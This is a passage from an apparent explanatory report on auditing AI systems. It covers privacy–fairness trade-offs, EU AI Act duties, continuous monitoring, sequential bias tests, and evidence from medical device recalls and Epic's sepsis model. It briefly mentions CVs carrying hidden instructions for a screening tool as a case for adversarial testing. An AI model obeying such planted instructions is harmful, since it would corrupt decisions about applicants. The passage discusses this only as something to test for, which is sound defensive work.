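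Some repairs help with two problems. More training data generally reduces membership leakage and makes adversarial training more effective. Making a model select all groups at the same rate can make it harder to infer someone's sex or race from its output. However, Duddu and colleagues cite an attack that still succeeds if the attacker knows which fairness method the developer used.

All final audit results should come from the same version of the system. If a vendor passes a bias audit in March and adds differential privacy in April, the March result applies to a version that won't be deployed.

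### Sensitive data for bias tests

An auditor needs to know applicants' ethnicity to compare selection rates between ethnic groups, but never collecting it would be safest for their privacy. Leaving ethnicity out of the model's inputs doesn't remove the need for this comparison, because the model can still treat groups differently. Amsterdam could measure Smart Check's gap between nationalities only because it had applicants' nationality on file.

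Privacy audits can need personal data too, because a vendor that deletes its training records can't run a membership test later.

In the EU, the GDPR places special restrictions on data about ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, among others. Sex and age are not on its list, so a test for gaps between men and women only has to meet the ordinary rules. The AI Act already gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using the restricted data to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick, the 2026 amendments extend that basis more widely to AI models and systems. The use has to be strictly necessary, with safeguards that include:

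- considering first whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough;
- replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes;
- controlling who has access;
- limiting further sharing;
- deleting the data in good time.

The amendment does not oblige anyone to test for bias, although Article 10 will still require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for it. The safeguards also leave what is necessary open to dispute. Synthetic CVs can show whether changing a name changes the score, but not how the tool treats actual applicants. An organisation that needs to know how it treats them has a fairly good case for using real data.

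Limits on sharing make it harder to give an outside auditor a copy of the records. With remote testing, the auditor instead sends code to the organisation, which runs it on its own computers and returns only the results. Lighthouse Reports tested Smart Check in roughly this way. But the auditor has to trust the organisation to use the right records and model, so it helps if she can watch the run.

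Aggregate testing reduces exposure further, because the auditor receives only totals, such as a confusion matrix for each group. But small totals can still reveal individual results. If a table shows that a tool rejected all four Asian women who applied, anyone who knows that a particular Asian woman applied can tell that it rejected her. Hiding the results for every group with fewer than ten people would prevent this, but could also hide serious discrimination.

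The organisation could instead add random noise to the totals. With a standard method and ε = 1, the noise in a single count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. That would move the selection rate of a group of 1,000 by about 0.14 percentage points, but the rate of a group of 17 by about 8. The noise therefore makes the audit's tables least accurate for small groups, a problem that private training can also cause in the model. It is often better to let the auditor see exact totals in confidence and publish less detailed ones.

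Deleting sensitive data promptly protects people, but it stops anyone from rerunning the audit. The organisation should at least keep the test code, the model version and the exact totals, so someone can check the calculations.

### How an average hides a trade-off

In this invented example, a bank's credit model leaks too much about past borrowers, so the bank retrains it with differential privacy. The test set is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

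| | Original model | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the large group (90% of applicants) | 92% | 90% |
| Accuracy for the small group (10% of applicants) | 88% | 80% |
| Gap between groups | 4 points | 10 points |
| Overall accuracy | 91.6% | 89.0% |
| Training records an attacker identifies, at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 5% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy falls by only 2.6 points because the small group has little effect on it. The error rate for that group rises from 12% to 20%, so the model makes two-thirds more mistakes about these applicants.

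Now suppose the bank combines the results into one score out of 100. It uses overall accuracy as the accuracy score, subtracts the gap from 100 to get a fairness score, and gives the original model 40 for privacy and the private model 90. The averages are:

- Original model: (91.6 + 96 + 40) / 3 = 75.9
- Private model: (89 + 90 + 90) / 3 = 89.7

The private model looks far better, even though the score includes fairness. If accuracy and fairness have equal weight, it scores higher unless privacy counts for less than about 8% of the total.

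The result also depends on the scale. If the bank subtracts ten points for each point of the gap, the fairness scores become 60 and 0, and the averages become 63.9 and 59.7. The original model now has the higher average, although the models and the test results are the same. Two auditors could each defend a different scale and recommend different models.

### Limits, scores and documented trade-offs

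Separate limits avoid this problem, because a good privacy result can't make up for a bad accuracy result. Before testing, the bank could require that accuracy be at least 85% for every group, that the gap between groups be at most 5 points, and that an attack identify at most 0.5% of training records. The original model would then fail on privacy, and the private model would fail on the small group's accuracy and on the gap. The bank could release neither, so its developers would have to look for a third model. They could, for example, privately train a pre-trained model, which might pass with 91% and 87% accuracy and 0.4% of records exposed.

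The bank needs the accuracy limit as well as the gap limit. With only a gap limit, the developers could pass by making the model worse for the large group, much as the adjustment in Chang and Shokri's experiment did.

Limits have drawbacks too. A model with 84.9% accuracy fails an 85% minimum, and each extra limit is another chance to fail by bad luck. Sometimes no model will meet them all. Weighted scores are most useful for choosing among models that have passed every limit, when the remaining differences are small enough to trade against each other.

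If no model passes, the bank may still want to use one because its current process is worse. It should then document the trade-off, listing every model it tested with the full results for each group, the reason for its choice, who is worse off because of it and who approved it. The audit report should still record that the model failed, because otherwise the bank could turn any failure into a pass by writing an explanation.

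Legislators and regulators should set the limits where fundamental rights are at stake. Until they do, the organisations that build and use the systems mostly decide how to trade off conflicting audit aims. The best person to decide is a named senior manager at the organisation using the system, who can refuse to deploy it and has to answer for the harm. Developers should supply the options, and auditors should check the results against limits set by someone else.

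The manager should also consult the people affected before seeing the results, as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council. In the bank's case, she would have to consult both past borrowers and new applicants, because neither can accept the trade-off for the other. The private model benefits past borrowers, whose records are in the training data, but its extra wrong decisions affect new applicants, especially those in the small group.

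## A single audit or continuous monitoring

The bank in the last example chose between two models using one test set. If the mix of applicants changes six months later, or the vendor retrains the model, those results may no longer describe the system that decides on loans. A point-in-time audit covers one version of a system, on one set of data, at one date. Continuous monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly while it is in use and acting when a measurement crosses a set limit.

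### What each approach can find

Before release, an auditor can create conditions that rarely occur in practice. Suppose one CV in 10,000 contains hidden instructions and the warehouse employer receives 1,000 CVs a month. Monitoring would supply about one example every ten months, and the staff might not recognise it, but testers can write 100 in an afternoon. They can also trigger dangerous failures without hurting anyone, and the employer can still refuse to buy the tool.

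Monitoring shows how the system performs with real users and under unplanned changes. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that tests before release can't fully predict a system's behaviour because people adapt to its outputs and find new uses for it. They add that companies can engineer good test results, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

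Continuous monitoring finds faults only after they have affected someone. Repairs are also harder in a live system. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the time pressure rules out retraining the whole model.

A silent trial avoids some of this. The system scores real, current cases, but staff don't see the scores, so a wrong score harms nobody. The trial can't show how staff will react to the scores. Testing that requires a small live pilot like Amsterdam's.

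### Changes that end an audit's validity

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Their proposals are for the developers of the most capable AI models, but the idea suits a hiring tool just as well:

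| Change | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor retrains the tool | All four audits |
| Cut-off | The employer lowers it from 60 to 50 | Error and selection rates for each group, attack success rate |
| Population | The employer starts hiring in another region | Bias and robustness audits |
| Purpose | Managers use the score for promotions | Everything, starting with the audit claim |
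| Supplier's component | A new CV reader | Robustness and security audits, selection rates |
| Attack methods | Researchers publish a stronger attack | Security or privacy tests |

If the auditor kept each applicant's score, she can recalculate the selection rates for a new cut-off in minutes. A change of purpose takes the most work, because a good regional manager needs different skills from a good warehouse supervisor, so the old judgements of who is qualified no longer apply.

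A fixed schedule, such as the yearly audits under Local Law 144, is a useful backstop but a poor way to decide when to audit again, since a vendor can change the model the day after an audit. The employer may not hear about the change if the tool relies on a language model that another company hosts. One precaution is to run the same 50 CVs through the tool every night. A shift in the scores larger than their normal variation shows that something has changed.

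*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" will require a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason not to update an old tool, even when an update would make it fairer.

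### What to monitor

For the hiring tool, a monitoring plan could look like this:

| Property | What to log | What arrives late | Limit that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Group, score, decision, version | Which applicants were qualified | Evidence of a gap above 5 points in selection rates |
| Accuracy and robustness | Type of input, score, recruiter's decision | Job performance | True positive rate below 80%, or a large change in inputs |
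| Security | Submissions per account, files opened, messages sent | Discovery of a successful attack | One confirmed unauthorised action |
| Privacy | Queries per account, training data used for each version | Complaints, proof of a leak | An attack identifies more than 0.5% of training records at a false positive rate of 0.1% |

The employer should name one person who can switch the tool off without the vendor's agreement, and a deputy for when she is away. She also needs another way to screen applicants, because a department that cut its recruiters when it bought the tool can't suddenly read 1,000 CVs a month. Some events, such as a confirmed theft of applicants' data, should trigger an immediate shutdown, while others should only trigger an investigation.

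Bias monitoring requires the employer to keep collecting data on which groups applicants belong to. The final text of the EU's 2026 amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), lets deployers as well as providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Job performance may take a year to judge, so the employer has to plan its comparisons before deleting the data.

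Outcomes often arrive too late to be a good early warning, so it helps to watch the inputs too. Drift is a distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. Lenders often measure it with the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category at the time of the audit with the share now:

> sum over categories of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

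Suppose 10% of CVs were scans at the time of the audit and 30% are now. The population stability index is 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.1) + (−0.2) × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift.

A large shift in inputs may do no harm if the tool reads scans well. A harmful change that leaves the inputs looking the same is more worrying. If the warehouse brings in robots, the experience that used to mark out a good supervisor may stop mattering, and only outcomes would reveal this because the CVs would look the same as before.

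### Why privacy and security need repeated tests

The employer can calculate selection rates from the tool's decisions, and error rates once the outcomes are known. It can learn very little about attacks from the same records. A CV with hidden instructions gets a high score, like a good applicant's CV. Someone who attempts membership inference can send ordinary-looking queries and do the rest of the attack on their own computer. A log with no incidents is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attacked the tool.

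The employer or vendor has to keep attacking the tool instead. A fixed suite of attacks can run on every new version, and human testers can return at intervals to try new attacks. The vendor should also repeat the membership test after each retraining.

Retraining also weakens privacy protection. If the vendor retrains every month on the same people's records, with ε = 1 each time, simple addition gives a weaker guarantee of ε = 12 for the year. More careful accounting can give a lower figure, but a buyer told "ε = 1" should ask whether it covers one version or all of them.

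### How long it takes to detect a gap

Suppose the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, the number of people needed in each group is:

> (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

If 100 men and 100 women apply each month, the employer needs about four months of data to detect a 10-point gap in the rates at which they advance. By then the tool has assessed 400 women, and about 40 fewer have advanced than would have at the men's rate. Detecting a smaller gap, with 50% of men and 45% of women advancing, would take about 1,560 people per group, or 16 months of data.

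Measuring error rates takes even longer. If 40 of every 100 applicants are qualified, the employer needs almost ten months to collect 385 qualified applicants in each group, plus time to find out who is qualified.

Testing each month's applicants separately is a tempting shortcut, but it produces false alarms. If the tool treats both groups equally, the chance that at least one of 12 independent monthly tests raises an alarm at the 5% level is:

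> 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46, or 46%

The employer could divide the 5% by 12 and test each month at about 0.4%, which keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%. But a single month's test would then have less than a 10% chance of detecting the ten-point gap, down from about 30%. Monthly tests also waste data, because each one ignores the earlier months.

Adding each month's data to the previous total avoids the waste but doesn't prevent the false alarms. Testing the growing dataset twelve times at the 5% level produces at least one false alarm about 20% of the time, and the risk keeps rising with further tests.

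### Tests that allow constant checking

A sequential test lets an auditor check the results as often as she likes and stop when the evidence is strong enough. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) builds such a test around an imaginary gambler who suspects that a system is unfair.

The gambler starts with $1. In each round, she bets on the tool's decisions about one man and one woman before seeing them. Suppose she stakes 20% of her money on the man doing better. If only the man advances, her $1 becomes $1.20. If only the woman advances, it becomes $0.80. If both advance or both fail, it stays the same. In general, each round multiplies her money by:

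> 1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)

A result is 1 for advancing and 0 for failing. λ is the auditor's stake, here 0.2, and a negative λ is a bet on the woman. The auditor may change λ after every round, using only the earlier results, and the method of Chugg and colleagues keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5.

If the tool selects men and women at the same rate, the bets are fair and the gambler will have $1 on average, whatever her strategy. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, she could stop whenever she reached $20 and average more than $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The auditor can declare the tool unfair when the gambler reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, even if the auditor checks after every applicant for years.

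If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the best stake is 0.2, and the gambler needs about 300 rounds on average to reach $20. That takes three months at 100 pairs a month. In practice she has to learn the right stake as she goes, so it could well take longer than the four months for an ordinary test. The advantage is greater when the gap is larger than expected. If the tool selected only 20% of women, she would reach $20 in about 32 rounds, or ten days, with a stake of 0.5. An employer waiting for its planned 385 people per group would need almost four months.

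Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. They compared it with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch of data without a correction occasionally caught an unfair model sooner than betting, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. A corrected version usually took longer than betting to catch one.

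The same test works when a system drifts. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for 400 rounds and then switched to an unfair one. The betting test still detected the change while keeping false alarms within the set limit, which the corrected permutation test did not always do. However, it may miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes.

With enough data, even a gap of half a point will trigger the basic test. An auditor can therefore set a tolerance, such as 5 points, and test whether the gap exceeds it. This takes longer because the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the gap and the tolerance. Detecting that a 10-point gap exceeds 5 points takes about four times as long as detecting that it exceeds zero.

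The betting test can't show that a tool is fair, only that there isn't yet enough evidence that it's unfair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) offers a test that can also show that a tool complies. After each query, the test compares how well the data fit the best explanation in which the tool is within the tolerance and the best one in which it is outside. The auditor stops when one explanation fits much better or when she runs out of queries.

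Audits often ended without a verdict when a model's gap was close to the tolerance. Testing true positive rates took more data than testing selection rates. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions helped only in some cases. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim exact error rates for their stopping limits, and they drew their queries from a fixed pool of cases. Their method is therefore better suited to an outside auditor with a limited number of queries than to an employer monitoring live decisions for years.

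### Outcomes that monitoring misses

Statistical methods cannot make up for outcomes that nobody records. The employer learns how well its new supervisors perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. A welfare office likewise learns very little about people it never investigated. A tool that wrongly rejects a tenth of all applicants can look excellent in the logs because they don't record those mistakes.

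The best remedy is to check some of these people at random. Suppose the tool rejects 640 of 1,000 applicants a month and a recruiter reads a random 5% of the rejected CVs, mixed with others so that she can't tell which were rejected. If about 16% of rejected applicants are qualified, as in the test on scanned CVs, she will find about five a month. After a year she will have found about 60 among 384 rejected CVs, and can estimate that between 12% and 20% of all rejected applicants are qualified. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem overall, but probably not in a small group.

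The auditor can check some kinds of cases more often than others, such as 50% of applicants just below the cut-off and 5% of the rest. Chugg and colleagues show how to correct for this by giving more weight to the cases she was less likely to pick. The test takes longer when the weights are more uneven.

A system's advice can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital tool warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 60 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 30 of the 60 from deteriorating. The log then shows 30 correct warnings and 70 false ones, so the tool's precision appears to be 30% when it was 60%. If the vendor retrains the model on that log, it may learn to classify patients like the 30 whom doctors helped as low risk.

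In policing, the same effect can make a poor tool look good. When police send officers to a neighbourhood because the tool predicted crime there, the officers record more crime, which seems to confirm the prediction.

Logging what staff did after each warning helps to interpret the outcomes. It can't show what would have happened without the warning, but a random comparison group can. A welfare office can fairly easily investigate some people its model didn't flag, but a hospital can hardly withhold warnings about dying patients. The hospital can instead run each new version beside the old one for a few weeks without showing staff the new version's warnings, although treatment prompted by the old version will affect the outcomes.

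### The EU's monitoring duties

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* defines its aim as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

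The vendor has the duty to monitor, but the employer holds most of the evidence. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, so a vendor that wants to know how the applicants selected by its system turned out should have the contract require the employer to share that data.

The Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The amendments dropped that power, partly to give providers more flexibility. The European Parliament and Council instead require guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the main high-risk rules start to apply. Providers must also report serious incidents. The Commission consulted on draft guidance for those reports in September 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it has not published a final version.

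The start date for monitoring is less clear. The amendments postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed sections contain the rules on which systems are high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, so a provider could reasonably ask what it has to measure compliance against. The duty will probably matter little in practice until those sections apply.

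### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

Requiring a new assessment for every change would discourage useful updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes its intended changes when it first seeks authorisation. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* lists the three parts of a plan under the FDA's August 2025 guidance: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan does not let a device keep learning on its own without limits, or let a manufacturer give it a new purpose.

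One manufacturer used a plan to update Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (its true positive and true negative rates) as the original. The manufacturer also had to make sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and to check that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the old one for any tested subgroup. These requirements are close to an audit claim written years before the version it applies to.

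Few manufacturers have such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. About 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect that unidentified barriers explain it. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the FDA only finalised its first guidance in December 2024.

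A change plan also doesn't ensure that anyone notices when a device needs changing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain more, but a hospital that has only the summary can't know whether they do. The hospital should ask what the manufacturer measures after sale and which results would make the manufacturer act.

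### Cost and detection rate

None of these studies compares audits before release with continuous monitoring on cost or detection rate. Chugg and colleagues compared ways of analysing the same data, and Dabek and colleagues counted plans but did not measure how many faults the plans prevented. For a direct comparison, researchers would have to apply both approaches to the same systems and record which faults each found, how many people each fault had harmed by then, and what each approach cost.

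Without that evidence, an organisation has to divide its budget between testing and monitoring according to the faults it fears most. Rare and severe failures justify more testing before release, because monitoring would find them slowly and only after someone had been harmed. Monitoring is better for small gaps that appear only over thousands of decisions, and for systems whose users or models change often. A hospital should therefore test its X-ray tool on portable machines before patients depend on it, but it can detect later drift only by monitoring the tool in use.

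## Do audits predict failures in use?

How much an organisation should spend on testing before release also depends on the tests' predictive validity, which is how well their results forecast what happens in use. A bias audit of hiring tools has some predictive validity if the tools that pass go on to treat groups more equally than the tools that fail. If there is no difference, passing the audit doesn't help predict how equally a tool will treat groups, however carefully the auditor calculated the result.

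### What would count as evidence

A convincing study needs audit scores from before release, a count of later failures in the same systems, and a comparison that allows for confounding, where some other factor affects both the scores and the failures. For example, a large vendor might get better audit scores because it employs more engineers, and also have more recorded failures because more people use its products. A simple comparison could then wrongly suggest that better scores lead to more failures.

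No published study appears to have tested, across many high-risk systems, whether bias, robustness, security and privacy scores from audits before deployment predict failures in use. Amsterdam's Smart Check is one of the few systems with bias measurements from both a test and real use, and its nationality gap reversed in the pilot. This case shows that a bias test before deployment can fail to predict bias in use, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

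*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports a retrospective check of the first 15 incidents in a single system, software that runs agents built on language models. The audit already in place would have fully caught none of the faults beforehand and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault. Checks added after the incidents would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again, so the audit was much better at preventing repeats than at anticipating new faults.

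The audit caught none of the 15 incidents, but the sample makes this result look worse than it is. With so few incidents, the true share that the audit would catch could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The sample also leaves out the audit's successes, because staff would presumably have repaired any fault it caught before that fault could cause an incident.

An audit can also predict failures poorly because its scores are unreliable. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined audits that alter a benchmark's questions to check whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. They found that details of the code could produce an audit's conclusions without being visible in the reported numbers. In their case study of two models and five benchmarks, no result qualified as confirmatory under their own checks.

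Noise of this kind weakens any correlation between audit scores and later failures. A standard formula from the theory of psychological testing gives the size of the effect:

> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the failure counts)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is not noise. If the true correlation between audit results and failures in use is 0.6, and the reliabilities of the two measurements are 0.5 and 0.4, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.27. A weak correlation can therefore mean that the audit is poor or that the failure counts are unreliable.

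### Recalls of medical devices

The closest large-scale evidence on this question comes from the United States, where the FDA publishes a list of AI medical devices it has authorised and a database of recalls. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a faulty product.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recall events. Of these events, 43.4% happened within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. But one device can have many recall events, and only 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year.

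Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall as devices with it, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.7. The odds are the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled. When recalls are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of recall risks. For example, if manufacturers recalled 3% of the devices with reported validation, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that they recalled about 8% of the others.

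The whole interval is above 1, so chance is a poor explanation. Confounding is a better explanation. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and these companies accounted for 53% of the devices but 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch products too early. Public companies may also sell more units, so more users could find a fault. The analysis adjusted for public ownership, clearance date and medical specialty, but not for the number of units in use.

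Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The raw counts resemble the earlier result:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

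Ren and colleagues then estimated hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which two groups of devices are recalled over time, counting only devices that have not yet been recalled. Unlike an odds ratio, a hazard ratio accounts for how long each device has been on the market. For devices with missing information, compared with devices with a reported study, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with a recall rate anywhere from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

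Ren and colleagues still describe this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. That leaves up to a one-in-five chance that missing information makes no difference or is associated with fewer recalls. The ratio of 1.39 doesn't apply to devices whose documents state that no study took place. For a typical device, the model's estimated risk of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% with missing information. These differences are much smaller than those in the raw counts.

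Other differences between the devices probably explain some of the shrinkage. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, but 2.1% of purely software products. The statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero, to avoid false findings among more than 30 variables. It is hard to know how much of the threefold gap in the raw counts would remain in a larger study.

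The same analysis gives a hazard ratio of 4.28, with an interval from 1.01 to 13.10, for devices flagged only by a European surveillance tool. The tool collects field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about corrective actions, from the regulators of 18 countries. Ren and colleagues recorded only whether a device had a notice by the end of the study, not whether the notice came before the recall, so the ratio doesn't show that monitoring predicts recalls better than evidence from before release does. A European notice and an American recall may be two announcements of the same fault. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no flag in either the European tool or the FDA's database of adverse events.

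Both studies used the FDA's list, and most of their devices must be the same, so the two studies do not count as independent confirmation. Their counts of recalled devices also differ, at 60 and 43. Lee and colleagues collected their data about three months later, which probably explains only part of the difference.

A recall is also a rough proxy for the failures that auditors look for. A manufacturer may recall a device because it overheats or has the wrong label. Among the recalled devices in the 2026 study, reports most often concerned how people used the product. But a model that misses more tumours in one group of patients may never be recalled, and a manufacturer can repair a fault with an ordinary software update, which Lee and colleagues did not count. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the general problem that accurate data collected for one purpose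 become misleading when someone uses them to support a different claim.

A missing study is an equally rough proxy for a failed audit, because a device with no reported test might have done well on one. To measure whether audit scores predict failures, researchers would need the scores, but *Study* (Hayes, 2025), a news report on earlier research into the same 903 devices, notes that sensitivity, specificity and AUC were typically unavailable. The research paper, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reports that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study had published details of the study's design.

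Research on other medical devices gives some reason to think that the quality of pre-market evidence matters. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices, not specifically AI. Most features of the devices and their pre-market studies had no clear association with serious recalls. But the most serious class of recall affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had no control group, compared with 6.3% of those whose main study had a concurrent control group. Only 20 devices had a recall of this class, so the percentages are uncertain. About 72% of recalls had causes that predated marketing, most often a design fault, and better testing could in principle have found some of these problems.

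### Artificial and natural changes

Researchers have studied robustness scores more directly by giving the same models artificial and natural tests. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The models sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The artificial conditions included noise, blur, simulated fog and small deceptive changes to the pixels. The natural conditions used unaltered images from other sources, such as a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test.

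Accurate models tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from ordinary accuracy:

> effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary test score

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new data, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If models with ordinary scores of 80% and 90% usually get 70% and 80% on the new data, the first model's effective robustness is 5 points and the second's is −4, although the second is still slightly more accurate.

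Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to the new photographs, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For deceptive changes, the correlation was −0.05. An auditor using either score to predict which models would hold up unusually well on the new photographs would have done little better than guessing.

The ordinary test score was a far better guide, predicting a standard model's accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly and doing nearly as well for two of the other three natural datasets. This is good evidence that ordinary tests can rank models correctly for a new setting of this kind. But all the standard models were less accurate on the new photographs, so a model's test score may overstate its accuracy in the new setting.

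These results are evidence against averaging many artificial corruptions into one robustness score, but a narrower test for a change the auditor expects may still be useful. Some corruptions, such as blur and altered brightness, were more informative than others, although none was a consistent predictor. The models tested are also old, and today's models have far more training data. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, but in 2020 the best result only narrowed the drop on the new photographs from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

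### The Epic sepsis model

Few medical models have had as many outside tests as the sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose records software many US hospitals use. The model scores patients repeatedly and alerts staff when a score crosses a threshold. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and measured 0.63, according to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the university's own account. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

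Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating, so Epic's result was a poor forecast of how the model would perform in hospitals. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores calculated after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

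Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the company trained it on Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals of the Tufts system near Boston. The results were:

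| Version and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First version, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 |
| First version, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second version, Epic's figures | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second version, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| Second version, Tufts, one score per patient | 0.86 |
| Second version, Tufts, every score | 0.62 |
| Second version, Tufts, every score, with repeat alerts muted | 0.53 |

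Epic's figures for the second version predicted the outside results well or were slightly too low. This is probably partly because both outside teams, like Epic, defined sepsis using a form of Sepsis-3. The four health systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients.

Even so, the AUROC left out much that a hospital needs to know. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to set the alert threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, the Michigan hospital would catch fewer than 60%. Between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the patients became ill within an hour of arrival, before they had the blood count that the model needs for a reliable score.

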